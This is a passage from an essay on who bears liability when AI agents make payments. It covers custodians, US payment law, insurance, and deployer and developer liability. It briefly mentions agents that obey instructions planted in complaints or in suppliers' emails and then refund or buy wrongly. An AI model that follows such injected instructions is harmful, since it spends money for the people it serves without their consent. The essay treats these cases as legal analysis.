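Investors accused Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley of using what they knew about Archegos's difficulties to sell billions of dollars of its favourite stocks ahead of the market. A federal appeals court ruled for the banks in September 2025 (Stempel, Reuters). It found that brokers dealing at arm's length owed Archegos no fiduciary duty, the duty to put its interests first (Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley, Goldman Prevail in Archegos-Tied Claims Appeal*, 2025). The Justice Department also investigated whether the banks had illegally coordinated their response, and closed the case without charges (Bloomberg Law's *Bank Collusion Probe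 in Archegos Meltdown Closes Without Charges*, 2026).

A bank on the other side of a swap is free to protect itself in ways that a trustee is not. A company that hires a payment service for its agent should therefore check which duties the service accepts, and write any missing ones into the contract.

A custodian can also refuse instructions or freeze an account. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that platforms should be held responsible if they exclude certified agents arbitrarily, favour their own products and call it security, or refuse requests without logging a reason. Logged reasons would help a company challenge a mistaken freeze. The custodian should send the details to the company rather than the agent, since an attacker who controls the agent could use them to learn how to get past the check.

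Courts and governments can compel a custodian to freeze assets, hand over records or drop a customer. Some people keep their own crypto keys to avoid this. But this power also protects theft victims, because a court can freeze stolen money much more easily at a bank than at a blockchain address whose key the thief holds.

A custodian's bad decisions about one client can endanger all the others. Archegos, a client of Credit Suisse, was a major factor in the bank's collapse in 2023, according to The Edge Singapore. Keeping customers' property separate from a payment service's own protects it if the service fails, but the customers may be unable to pay anyone until a replacement is running.

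These dangers grow if a few providers hold the money and credentials of most agents. *Bank Policy Institute AI Agents Raise New Questions Around Liability*, from Rep. Foster's office, describes a congressional hearing that covered payments by agents, where a questioner feared a "vertical monopoly" that would crush competition. A provider that sells its own agent has a reason to refuse competitors' agents, as Amazon already does in its store.

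A customer's main defence against a bad custodian is to leave, which is also the shareholder's only real power in Berle and Means's account. Leaving works only if the customer has another custodian to move to and can take its mandates and records along. One advantage of having only a few custodians, though, is that three large payment services would notice 10,000 agents buying gloves much sooner than 500 small ones would.

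### Should the custodian judge instructions or just execute them?

An executing custodian checks that an instruction is genuine and within the mandate, then carries it out. It is cheap and predictable, and has few grounds for refusing. A judging custodian also asks whether the instruction is sensible. It can catch harmful orders that no written rule forbids, but it delays some good ones, charges for the risk it takes on and becomes a second decision-maker that someone has to oversee. Directed trustees in the United States are close to executing custodians, while European depositaries have some of the duties of a judging custodian.

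Whether a custodian's judgment is worth paying for depends on how much the mistakes cost. Suppose an agent places 10,000 orders a year, of which 10 are harmful. A custodian that judges each order stops 8 of the harmful ones and wrongly delays 2% of the harmless ones, and each delay costs $30 of staff time.

| | Each harmful order costs $2,000 | Each harmful order costs $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented | $16,000 | $4,000 |
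| Cost of wrong refusals | About $6,000 | About $6,000 |
| Net result of judging, before the custodian's fee | $10,000 saved | $2,000 lost |

The company should therefore pay for judgment on large or unusual orders and leave the small ones to fixed rules.

Credit Suisse staff used their discretion to lower the deposits, soften the test and raise the limit for Archegos. An automatic rule that increased deposits as the positions became riskier would have been harder to negotiate away. Discretion is much safer if a custodian can use it only to tighten the written limits, by holding an order or asking for approval.

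### Who pays when an authorised action does harm?

In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines asking an agent to plan a family holiday for up to $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The user authorised the spending and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered, so no payment control has failed.

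The main question in US payment law is whether a payment was authorised. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains how the answer depends on the type of payment.

| Payment | When the law treats it as authorised | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from a consumer's bank account | The consumer gave the agent the credentials, even if the agent then went beyond its instructions. | The consumer |
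| Consumer credit card | The agent had actual, implied or apparent authority. | The consumer, or the merchant if the consumer successfully disputes goods as not accepted or not delivered as agreed |
| Business payment order or wire transfer | The bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure, agreed in advance, in good faith. | The business, even if nobody authorised the payment |

These rules favour a custodian that only carries out orders. A bank that follows the agreed procedure is generally protected, and it gains little legally by asking whether an order makes sense. Goodwin thinks the law between customers and banks is largely settled, and sees the greater risk in disputes between users and the companies that provide the agents, which no statute resolves.

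Banks' lawyers are more concerned. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that banks may be taking on liability for agents' mistakes without realising it, because the rules for consumer accounts also require them to correct "errors", including incorrect transfers. Goodwin's reading seems stronger when a customer willingly gave an agent the login and the bank carried out the order exactly. A bank that sent the wrong amount would have a weaker defence.

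When a cardholder disputes a payment as unauthorised, the merchant usually has to prove that the customer authorised it or lose the money. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) asks how a merchant could prove this when an agent placed the order. Visa now requires companies that offer agent payments to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match it and keep records. This should produce better evidence, but evidence that the user authorised $5,000 for a holiday doesn't settle who pays if the agent books the wrong weekend.

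### Penalties that an agent cannot feel

Custody law assumes that the people it regulates have something to lose. An adviser can lose its registration, a depositary must replace lost securities, and a fraudster like Hwang can receive a long prison sentence. An AI agent can approve a payment, but it cannot own anything or be sued, so US law has to attribute each of its acts to a person or company, as Hoppe explains in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?* (2026). The US rules for licensing companies that move money also assume human involvement, according to Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*

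*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that punishing the company that used an agent gives it a reason to prevent the next accident, but leaves open what would keep the agent itself from taking a harmful shortcut. Liability affects the agent only through the controls the company installs. If the company doesn't know which controls work, the threat of a lawsuit won't make its agent any safer.

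*The Agent Economy* (2026) suggests having agents post cryptocurrency as collateral for the damage they might do. Victims could then collect compensation without a lawsuit, although an agent would be no more afraid of losing the deposit than of going to prison. For the supply agent, $40,000 would cover the largest loss in the earlier calculation. If the company could otherwise earn 5% on that money, the deposit would cost it $2,000 a year. Someone other than the agent would have to hold the deposit.

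Insurance is cheaper because many companies share the cost. If there is a 1% chance each year that the supply agent loses the full $40,000, the expected loss is $400 a year. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that insurance settles who pays but can make companies careless unless liability depends on verified limits on the agent. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) examines what an insurer would have to measure and links an agent's observed behaviour and the customer's exposure to likely losses.

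Agents built on one model can fail together, which is a bigger difficulty. An insurer with 10,000 such customers would expect claims of $4 million in an average year. One faulty update could produce claims of $400 million in a week, and an insurer that had set aside only a few million could not pay them.

### Deployer, developer or custodian?

The deployer is the company that puts an agent to work. It chooses the mandate and the cap, and it benefits from the agent's work. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that published incidents have made the kinds of harm agents cause foreseeable, even when nobody could predict the exact mistake. If so, no responsible director could deploy an agent without limiting its authority and keeping a way to revoke it.

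*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies existing law to a complaints agent that obeys a planted instruction and refunds the wrong person. It predicts that a court would treat the agent as the deployer's instrument, so the deployer would be bound by what the agent did.

Holding deployers liable is simple and rewards companies that set sensible caps, but a deployer cannot repair the model. If one flaw costs each of 10,000 companies $500, none of them has much reason to investigate, even though together they lose $5 million.

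Developers can fix such a flaw for everyone at once. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues for strict liability, under which a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, a bill that would remove some obstacles to third-party lawsuits against developers. *Operational Agency* (2026) adds that a developer should not be able to blame a user for failing to step in when the developer's own design hid what the agent was doing.

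The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026. The directive makes software producers strictly liable for defects, including those that arise when a system learns after its sale. A court can presume a defect if the producer withholds technical evidence the court has ordered. But the directive compensates individuals for harms such as injury and damaged property, so it would not help a company whose agent wasted its money. The EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses renewed calls to fill the gap.

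Developers can fairly object that they don't set the caps. A developer who had to pay for every bad purchase would charge careful customers for the losses of careless ones, or forbid its agents to spend money at all.

The custodian sees each payment and can stop it. Some custodians are volunteering to pay for agents' errors. American Express plans to protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by an agent's error, as Kubinec reported in *American Express releases tools to build AI payments* (2026). American Express' *The next generation of commerce* says that the agent must be registered and must send American Express the customer's authenticated purchase intent, which the company can then compare with the purchase. A law forcing every custodian to offer such cover would push them all into judging instructions, which would add costs and lead to more refusals.

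Both Wagman and *Delegation Rights* would place each loss on whoever was best able to prevent it, which is more promising than choosing one party for every case. For the supply agent, it would work roughly as follows:

- If the agent buys forty boxes of gloves that nobody needs, the company pays, because it set the mandate.
- If the payment service sends $800 when the limit was $500, the service pays the difference.
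- If an update makes the agent obey instructions hidden in suppliers' emails, the developer pays for the resulting purchases. The company bears part of the loss if it had set no cap.

To apply this rule, someone has to establish what each party did, and the agent's own account is poor evidence. The payment service's records and a dated copy of the mandate would settle the $800 case in minutes. Settling the hidden-instructions case would also require the emails the agent read and the version of the model it ran on, which perhaps only the developer has.

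Companies are unlikely to agree on such a rule on their own because, as Wagman notes, each would prefer that someone else bear the loss. But when the card industry introduced chip cards, it shifted certain counterfeit losses to whichever party had not adopted the technology, which gave everyone a strong reason to upgrade. A similar rule for agents could place the loss on a company that gave its agent a card number when a capped payment service was available, or on a service that offered no cap.
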